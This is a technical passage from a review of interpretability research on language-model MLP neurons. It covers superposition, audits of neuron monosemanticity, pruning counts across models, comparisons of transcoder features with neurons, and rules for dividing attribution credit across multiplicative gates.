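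For a narrow layer, the proof is short. Suppose the reading vectors of all the neurons are linearly independent, and the down vectors are too. Any mixture of the matrices of $m$ neurons then has rank $2m$, so the only mixtures of rank 2 are the matrices of individual neurons. This requires at least twice as many stream dimensions as neurons, whereas layers usually have more neurons than dimensions. For wider layers, we can compare the number of constraints with the number of unknowns. In a bilinear layer of Muse Glimmer's size, about 399 million weights have to match about 147 billion distinct entries of the symmetric tensor, so a second exact solution seems very unlikely, although counting doesn't prove it.

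SwiGLU layers leave even less freedom in the choice of neurons. If two SwiGLU layers compute the same function, their even parts agree, so the matching bilinear layers also compute the same function. The odd parts of the SwiGLU layers must also agree, which generally rules out swapping the gate and up vectors or rescaling the gate. A gated layer's function therefore very probably determines its neurons. This argument covers only exact equality, so a quite different set of neurons could still closely approximate the function on the inputs that occur in practice.

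### Why features might not line up with neurons

A model's features, the concepts it represents, need not line up with a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but they stress that it does not guarantee that the neuron is interpretable.

Superposition is the main reason for doubt. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are almost perpendicular. If features are rarely active together, a network can give each one its own direction and represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like weak activity in others. For example, if five features are evenly spaced around a plane, each has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbors. A ReLU with a threshold above 0.31 removes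 these false readings when only one feature is active, at full strength. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to store synthetic features in fewer dimensions. When features were always active, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons have to be polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a layer with two neurons represents two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

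Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, distinguishes storing many features in a space with few dimensions from computing more functions than a network has nonlinear units. Only the first applies to the residual stream, while both apply to the neurons of an MLP layer.

### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6

Tigges and colleagues listed three ways neurons could turn out to be the wrong units, and tested all three on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description, or no description might be precise enough to predict when and how strongly they activate.

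The first test was the pruning experiment, which removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token and raised the loss by only 2.9%. It also hurt the model's reasoning, so the removed activations did matter. Still, this result is hard to explain if the neurons are arbitrary axes. If we rotated a large layer's activations at random, the new coordinates would be roughly normally distributed, and the largest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the total squared size. Squared size isn't loss, so we can't compare the two figures directly, but pruning the other coordinates would remove most of the layer's output.

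For the second test, Tigges and colleagues looked at each neuron's role instead of the theme of its top texts. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, then clustered these subcircuits into "modes", each a distinct function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had a few modes, and some of these neurons were polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

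A small number of modes could also be an artifact of the clustering, which might group the activations of any direction into a few functions. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random-direction baselines. This is the right kind of control because the claim is that neurons are better units than other directions in the same space, not just that people can describe them.

For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because knowing the general topic would often be enough. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with these predictions, this repaired 73% of the repairable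 damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also helped to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so they are informative about inputs outside the sample.

The tests gave the best results on strong activations, which the model also depends on most. They provide less evidence about the weak, closed-gate activations, whose combined effect can be large.

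### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

From an audit of the dense model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

Earlier work was far less encouraging. Cammarata's essay cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models. For example, the neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text.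 In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was the next word.

Cammarata says the main cause of the remaining mess is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function expands during training to include related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result looks like an arbitrary mixture, but the neuron's training history explains it. Superposition, by contrast, would group unrelated features.

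The strongest evidence for this account comes from image models. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Among versions of the new network spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together.

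The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily. The figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. For example, two translations of the same idiom could count as one job or two.

*DUNE* (2026) gives examples that fit the estimate less well. Its method splits a neuron into subunits, each with a narrower pattern of activity. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, neuron 139 responds to both web styling and conversational prose, neuron 331 to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Descriptions of the three neurons scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 on an automated test, so a high score didn't rule out a mixture. Three examples from a very small model don't show how common such neurons are. They are also compatible with Cammarata's account if smaller networks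 have coarser neurons, although a concept that covers both mathematical notation and everyday prose would be unusually broad.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's pruning result comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixture-of-experts. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

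Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose in every dense family:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
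| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a network could use 286,000 neurons on a token and still have a clear description for each. But a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every part of it is readable. Part of the increase may come from the budget, which is 2.9% of the loss and therefore stricter for larger models, whose loss is lower.

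The study also raises two doubts about mixture-of-experts models. Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons if we include the always-active expert that Goodfire left whole. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12%, still above 7.8%.

The other doubt concerns selectivity. A neuron is selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

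*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses groups of neurons as the unit. It searches for small "communities" whose removal changes a prediction and whose presence is nearly enough to preserve it. In one case, keeping only six neurons and four always-active ones from the MLPs of six layers largely preserved the prediction. The method found no such community for many prompts, either because it missed one or because the computation involves too many neurons.

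### The choice of text

All these measurements depend on the text run through the model. A neuron that has one mode on ordinary web text can have a second on text missing from the sample. Shone and Dunlap list an earlier finding, that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, among the reasons the field moved away from neurons.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice matters most for safety, because researchers want to predict a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, glitch tokens, jailbreaks, system prompts, and prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads. It reports no measurements, so how much neurons' roles would change on such text is an open question. The texts that Goodfire's agents wrote are a partial answer, since they pushed neurons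 beyond their range in the corpus, but the agents were trying to confirm a description and not to find a second role.

### Where is the superposition?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need for compression. Linsefors gives four reasons:

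- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
- VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into simpler components, found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

Muse Glimmer's dimensions illustrate the second reason. Its neurons, about a million in total, write to a stream of 6,656 dimensions. That is about 156 neurons per dimension, so their down vectors have to overlap. Each layer has three neurons per stream dimension. The fourth reason is the only direct measurement, and it depends on how completely VPD's components capture what the model does.

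Heimersheim still thinks superposition in the neurons is more likely than not. Language models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons, especially when they look up facts, and Heimersheim sees no way for them to do this if each neuron has only one meaning. Cammarata's experiments with very small layers, some cut down to 10 neurons, don't settle the question either. Superposition works well only in high dimensions, so we would expect to find none in such small layers whichever view is right.

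Who is right depends on whether each fact needs its own computation. If a fact emerges from a combination of neurons for related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest, a model can store many more facts than it has neurons without using any neuron for unrelated purposes, just as a small alphabet can spell many words. But if many facts need dedicated lookups, Heimersheim's argument holds.

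Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, some of a model's weights would still be hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats neurons as polysemantic, but describes a problem that would remain with a perfect set of features. One unit influences another through the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the other reads. Since there are far more units than dimensions in the stream they share, many of these dot products are large by chance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many such connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. So a strong match between one neuron's down vector and a later neuron's gate vector may be a real step in a computation or a side effect of crowding, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

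## Do learned features find anything the neurons miss?

When neurons looked unreadable, researchers usually trained a second network and studied that instead. For an MLP layer, this was usually a transcoder, which approximates the layer's input-output map with many more hidden units, only a few of them active on each token. If a layer packs several concepts into each neuron, the extra units should give each concept its own unit. But a transcoder could also approximate the layer well by copying its neurons. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

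### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a network reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + c$$

Training minimizes $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalizes differences from the MLP's output, and the second pushes most hidden units to zero. Each hidden unit, called a feature, reads one direction (its encoder) and writes one direction (its decoder). Many later transcoders replace the ReLU with alternatives such as JumpReLU, which passes a reading on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero, or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

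Transcoders make it easier than sparse autoencoders do to trace how one feature affects another, because a transcoder describes a step of computation rather than the contents of a vector. When the input changes slightly, an active transcoder feature always responds in proportion to the change's dot product with its encoder, whereas a gated neuron's response also depends on its gate and up readings, which vary from token to token.

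Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature helps activate another feature after the MLP, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same in other sentences. With a transcoder, an analyst can read both connections from the weights.

Neurons also did worse than learned features in early comparisons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had built "replacement models" from transcoders and found that neurons were less accurate substitutes than transcoder features. The same year, Paulo and colleagues found that learned features scored higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability.

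### What a copy of a neuron looks like

A transcoder feature has one encoder and can't produce a negative activation, so it takes two features to copy a gated neuron, one for each pole. For the toy neuron, the first feature reads (1, 1) and writes $+w_d$. The second reads (1, −1) and writes $-w_d$. These are the neuron's effective encoders, with the negative one reversed so that the reading is positive when that pole is active. If both features use JumpReLU with a threshold of 3, the pair behaves much like the neuron:

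| Input $x$ | Neuron's activation | First feature | Second feature | Pair's multiple of $w_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 5.28 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (2, −3) | −5.28 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −3) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair reproduces the strong activations approximately and drops the faint ones from a closed gate.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder matches a neuron's effective encoder and its decoder matches the same neuron's down vector, both with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions in such wide streams have cosines near zero, so these matches are not due to chance. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster, although the cosine threshold that best separates them from the other features varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

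The activations usually match too. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, the matched neuron's activation was an almost perfect predictor of whether a feature was active when both cosines were high, but a poor one when only the decoders matched. The features are more selective than the neurons. In layer 22, the median feature was active about a third as often as its matched neuron, even though the neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 strongest on a token.

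### How common the copies are

Neuron features make up a small part of most transcoders but a large part of their activity. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they account for 8.9% of the features and 64% of feature activations, because they are active more than ten times as often as other features.

The table shows their share of activations in seven of the transcoders. The first two columns are averages over half of the model's layers, with a cutoff of 0.7. The last column covers only the layer two-thirds of the way through, with a cutoff of 0.6.

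| Model | First half | Second half | Two-thirds depth, looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 65% |

The study's main result, that neuron features make up over half of activations in late layers, depends on the cutoff and the choice of layer. With the stricter cutoff, neuron features average more than half of activations in the later layers of only 7 of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers, so a transcoder has the most chance to add something there. They are nearly absent from the first layers of Gemma 3 4B, but two transcoders show the opposite trend.

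### Neuron features in an addition circuit

Weight similarity doesn't show that the model depends on these features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which Feucht and colleagues had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons respond periodically to the numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and write to a 16-dimensional subspace. In the widest published transcoder for this layer, 87 features write strongly to the same subspace. Of these, 63 closely match neurons and 24 match them only loosely.

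| Removed from the layer's output | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | almost unchanged |

The drop to 30.6% is strong evidence that the transcoder captured the circuit. The evidence that the neuron features alone captured it is weaker, since removing them left three-quarters of the answers correct. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 loosely matched features artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them together with the other 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points, so they seem to carry part of the computation that becomes important once the other features are gone.

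A second case involved features that track how far along a line of text a token is, which helps a model predict line breaks. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest such features followed the response of a single neuron. A looser search across all layers found 142 candidates, only 27 of which were neuron features.

### Which features respond as the layer does

A transcoder can predict a layer's output without computing it in the same way. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. On a given token, the two are

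$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \sum_n w_d^{(n)}\,(\nabla a_n)^\top, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \mathrm{active}} d_i\,e_i^\top$$

where $a_n$ is a neuron's activation and $e_i$ and $d_i$ are a feature's encoder and decoder. The comparison treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine. For a layer that contains only the toy neuron, the first feature of the copied pair has a cosine of 0.96 with the neuron's Jacobian on (2, 3).

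In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. The definition of a neuron feature explains part of this difference, because a feature that matches an active neuron has to resemble that neuron's term in the sum. It doesn't explain why the other features together add almost nothing.

Transcoder features and neurons both miss most of the layer's local behavior. A cosine of 0.3 between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's means that about 9% of the squared size of the layer's Jacobian lies along the transcoder's. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the layer's strongest neurons, keeping as many as the transcoder had active features, and the cosine was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's in late layers. The test covers only small changes to the input, so the other features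 could still matter under larger interventions.

### Training the same transcoder twice

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when training is repeated from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

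| Type and number of features | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the TopK transcoders, most recurring features are neuron features at every size except the largest, where 48% are. The number of recurring features levels off near 20,480, the number of poles in the layer. This suggests that widening the dictionary doesn't keep adding new stable units.

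By contrast, at least 54,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's recurring features don't closely match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski can't explain them and list this as a limitation. The Gemma transcoders in the earlier table also use JumpReLU, so we can't dismiss their other features as random artifacts of training.

For TopK, there is good evidence that many of the other features are left over from random initialization. Their encoders kept a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, whereas neuron features kept almost no similarity to theirs. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. The training objective therefore only loosely determines a feature's direction, and a transcoder's weights partly reflect how they were initialized.

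Even a gated network trained to imitate an MLP layer doesn't have to recover the layer's original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated networks of several widths to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The network as wide as the original layer reproduced 72.6% of its neurons. The network one-eighth as wide reproduced only 0.9% of them but still explained 85% of the variance in the layer's output.

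### Putting the pruned neurons back into the model

Researchers score a substitute for an MLP layer in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained measures how far the substitute's output is from the layer's. The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the substitute replaces the layer. Lower is better for both.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 32 and 128 of the strongest activations per layer and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this did badly on both measures. That is unsurprising, since inneratom-ai's counts imply that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer to keep its loss nearly unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ per layer to correct the pruned output $y$:

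$$\hat{y} = W\,y + b$$

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders in Gemma and the other models tested, but they still left more variance unexplained. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input closed some of that gap but didn't improve the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture affects reconstruction but not the model's behavior.

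The comparison slightly favors the neurons, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which they did better, while the published transcoders had no such tuning. On another measure, how much of a prediction's causal graph runs through the chosen units instead of through error terms, Gemma's published transcoders beat the neurons with 10 to 100 active units, the range analysts normally use.

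### Word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks, on topics such as sentiment, programming languages and toxicity, to compare how well neurons and transcoder features represent concepts. For each task, a simple classifier used one neuron pole or one transcoder feature. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Neurons scored slightly higher in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07.

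The few tasks on which transcoders did better mostly involved detecting a specific pair of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore collected 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", along with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. They tested the first six layers, and in Gemma 3 4B the best neurons still separated the phrases from the negative examples with a mean AUC of 0.988.

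A neuron with a high AUC doesn't necessarily represent the phrase, because the neuron may also respond to much else. The text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. This is the clearest case of transcoders finding something that single neurons miss. A transcoder with 262,000 features has enough to use one for every common phrase, which a layer with 10,240 neurons does not.

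How many of these features a transcoder finds depends on its training. On Qwen 3 4B, neurons matched the phrase in 0.6% of cases and a standard TopK transcoder matched it in 2.6%. A transcoder whose training also required smaller subsets of its features to work on their own matched it in 21.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such phrases as units. A detector can be accurate and easy to label even if no later layer uses the phrase as a unit.

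Mixture-of-experts models may narrow the gap. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the neurons in the routed experts matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. But some of this may come from routing, which inneratom-ai found explains much of an expert neuron's apparent selectivity.

### Weaker activations and the colour red

Neurons also become harder to interpret below their strongest activations. In one test, a language model saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to assign a new excerpt to the right unit. When the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, the model did about as well with neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with the neurons.

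A prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can help. Three neurons in the same layer activate on the Russian word, and none of them stands for red alone:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general.
- Neuron 10102 responds to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

A TopK transcoder contained two features whose strongest activations were all on "red" and which matched no single neuron closely. Four neurons were enough to approximate the decoder of one of them:

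$$d \approx 0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

Each $n$ is a neuron's down vector. The combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature thus picks out the cases where the "red or transparent" neuron and the colour neuron point to the same meaning. However, the published Gemma transcoder had no such feature for this prompt, and its nearest equivalent mixed "red" with "transparent" as the neuron does.

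This is one hand-picked example, but combinations of neurons seem to be common. When a feature from the published transcoder was active, the neuron closest to it was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was in that top 128 75% of the time.

An analyst may not need a transcoder to find such combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons and used k-means to group each one's activating texts by which other neurons were active. A language model could match a new text to the right group 93.3% of the time. Grouping the texts by transcoder feature gave 79% to 94%, depending on the transcoder. In a harder version, the model had to identify a group from the texts that activated its four closest neurons, and k-means did best, with 76.4%. Tigges and colleagues similarly split a neuron's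 activity into modes without training a dictionary.

### Untested models and other comparisons

All 13 transcoders imitate dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and most of the detailed tests used a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. The text was mostly English, and all the interpretability scores came from language models or other automated measures.

The study's transcoders for a mixture-of-experts model did poorly. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has about one feature per pole and could in principle copy every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two on one layer. The one that started from random directions matched only 25.6% of the layer's neurons, and the one that started from neuron directions matched 44.0%. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the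 layer has neurons, which in practice rules out using them on mixture-of-experts models.

Other comparisons of neurons and learned features are also mixed. Ye and colleagues found in 2025 that neurons above an activation threshold could match sparse autoencoders on standard tests. In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, neurons matched trained methods at steering but usually not at detection. Paulo and colleagues found that learned features had higher interpretability scores than neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say their own results explain that gap but don't close it.

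## How is credit divided when two signals are multiplied?

Tracing a prediction back through a model requires deciding how much each earlier component contributed to each neuron. This is easy for a linear reading $w\cdot x$. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, $x = \sum_k c_k$, so component $k$ contributes $w\cdot c_k$. A gated neuron multiplies two readings. If one component opens the gate and another supplies the up reading, the activation depends on both, and there is no single obvious way to divide the credit between them.

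Suppose three components wrote the toy neuron's input (2, 3). The embedding wrote (0.5, 1), an attention head wrote (1.5, 0) and an earlier neuron wrote (0, 2). The head only helps to open the gate, the earlier neuron only adds to the up reading, and the embedding does a little of each. (We ignore the rescaling before the layer.)

The most direct test is to remove a component and recompute the activation, which is 5.28 with all three present. It falls by 4.35 without the head, by 3.52 without the earlier neuron and by 2.83 without the embedding. Each drop is correct for its own removal, but they add up to 10.7, about twice the activation, so they aren't shares of it. Removal also takes a separate run for every component, which is impractical with a million neurons. Most methods use the gradient instead, because one backward pass gives it for all components.

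### Why gradient times input counts a product twice

Gradient times input scores a component by the dot product of its output with the gradient of the quantity we want to explain. For a linear function without a constant term, the scores add up to the function's value.

For a gated neuron, researchers usually simplify Swish first. Since $\mathrm{Swish}(g) = \sigma(g)\,g$, they hold the factor $s = \sigma(g)$ at its value on the current input, here 0.88, as if it didn't depend on $g$. The neuron is then the product $s\,g\,u$, and component $c_k$ gets the score

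$$s\,\big[(w_g\cdot c_k)\,u + g\,(w_u\cdot c_k)\big]$$

Each of the two terms sums to $s\,g\,u$ over all components, so the total is 10.57, twice the activation. If the sigmoid were not frozen, the total would be 11.83, because the gradient would also include the sigmoid's slope.

The factor of two comes from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ for every $\alpha$, then differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

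$$x\cdot\nabla f(x) = k\,f(x)$$

A linear function has $k = 1$. The product of two linear readings has $k = 2$.

The doubled scores for the head, the earlier neuron and the embedding are 3.96, 3.52 and 3.08, fairly close to the effects of removing them. For one neuron, doubling also leaves the ranking unchanged. But it causes problems when credit passes through several layers. The score for a path through ten gated MLPs is multiplied by 1,024, while the score for a path that skips them along the residual stream is unchanged, so the two scores are no longer comparable.

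### The half rule

The half rule halves the credit each time it passes back through a multiplication. In code, we can replace a product $z$ with

$$\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12\,[z]_{\mathrm{const}}$$

where the gradient calculation treats the second term as a constant. The value stays the same and the gradient is half as large. The scores for the head, the earlier neuron and the embedding become 1.98, 1.76 and 1.54, which add up to 5.28.

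Attribution researchers say that scores satisfy completeness, or conservation, when they add up to the quantity they explain. To extend this property to a whole model, Arora and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and the divisor in RMS normalization. This makes every operation outside the gated MLPs linear, and they prove that the half rule then keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. Bias terms would absorb some of the credit, but most current models have none.

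Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input (here zero) to the actual input, gives the same rule if we freeze the sigmoid. The neuron's gradient then grows in proportion to the distance along the line, so its average is half its final value. If we let the sigmoid vary, integrated gradients gives 2.94 to the first coordinate and 2.34 to the second, whereas the half rule gives 2.64 to each.

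### Other ways to split the product

Researchers have proposed several other rules, mostly for older gated networks. The table shows how much credit each one gives to the toy neuron's gate and up branches.

| Rule | Gate, at (2, 3) | Up, at (2, 3) | Gate, at (2, −3) | Up, at (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.64 | 2.64 | −2.64 | −2.64 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 5.28 | 0 | −5.28 |
| Proportional to value | 1.96 | 3.33 | 7.52 | −12.80 |
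| Proportional to absolute value | 1.96 | 3.33 | −1.96 | −3.33 |

Signal-take-all gives all the credit to the branch that carries the content, on the grounds that a gate only controls how much of a signal gets through. This reasoning fits a sigmoid gate better than a Swish gate, which can also amplify. In a SwiGLU layer, the rule is equivalent to freezing the entire gate output, which makes the layer linear in the up branch. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) proves this equivalence for products in general. It also proves that the half rule is gradient times input with half of the product held constant, so switching between the two rules takes only a small change to the code.

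When the branches have opposite signs, splitting credit in proportion to their values gives one branch more than the whole activation and the other a share of the opposite sign. For example, if the gate is 2 before SiLU and the up branch is −3, the activation is −5.28, but the gate gets +7.52 and the up branch gets −12.80. Splitting by absolute value avoids this. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), a study of brain scans, uses absolute values because signal-take-all ignores the gate's contribution. It compares the branches after their activation functions, since the values before them have no upper limit.

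A SwiGLU neuron has no such bounded values. Doubling the toy neuron's up vector and halving its down vector leaves the output unchanged but lowers the gate's share from 37% to 23%, so the split depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

We can also keep the interactions separate and skip the division. The gate and up vectors tell us how much each component adds to each reading, and multiplying these amounts gives one number for every pair:

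| Gate reading from | Up reading from the embedding | Up reading from the earlier neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Attention head | 1.32 | 2.64 |

The four entries add up to 5.28, and half of that comes from the head opening the gate for the earlier neuron's content. The table is Sharkey's expansion of a bilinear layer, with the frozen sigmoid as an extra factor. Splitting each entry equally between the two components in its pair gives the half rule, and the Shapley value from game theory would divide it the same way. The drawback is the table's size, since 1,000 components make a million pairs for every neuron.

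*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) separates the two roles more compactly. It writes a neuron's effect on a target direction as the product of the gate output ("activation"), the up reading ("content"), and the dot product of the down vector with the target. For example, the 5.07 that the toy neuron added to the score for "dog" splits into $1.76 \times 3 \times 0.96$.

### From LSTM gates to transformers

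These rules belong to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that redistributes a model's output score backwards, one layer at a time, while keeping the total constant. LRP's developers had to choose a rule for products to handle LSTMs, which multiply signals by gates. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares the candidate rules and supports signal-take-all with a derivation from a Taylor expansion. The half rule had no such derivation at the time.

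The half rule also did badly in tests. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a sequence, then measured how well the credit at those two positions correlated with the numbers. The correlation was above 99.9% for both numbers with signal-take-all, but 29% for the first and 51% for the second with the half rule.

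They then deleted the highest-scoring words from movie reviews that a larger LSTM had classified correctly. On a scale where deleting random words is 0 and a slow word-by-word search is 100, signal-take-all reached 97, gradient times input 66 and the half rule −3.

A likely reason is that an LSTM multiplies its memory by a gate at every step. If credit is halved at each multiplication, the stored content has at most 1/1,024 of it after ten steps, and the rest goes to the gates. A transformer passes content along the residual stream by addition, so credit can skip a layer without being halved.

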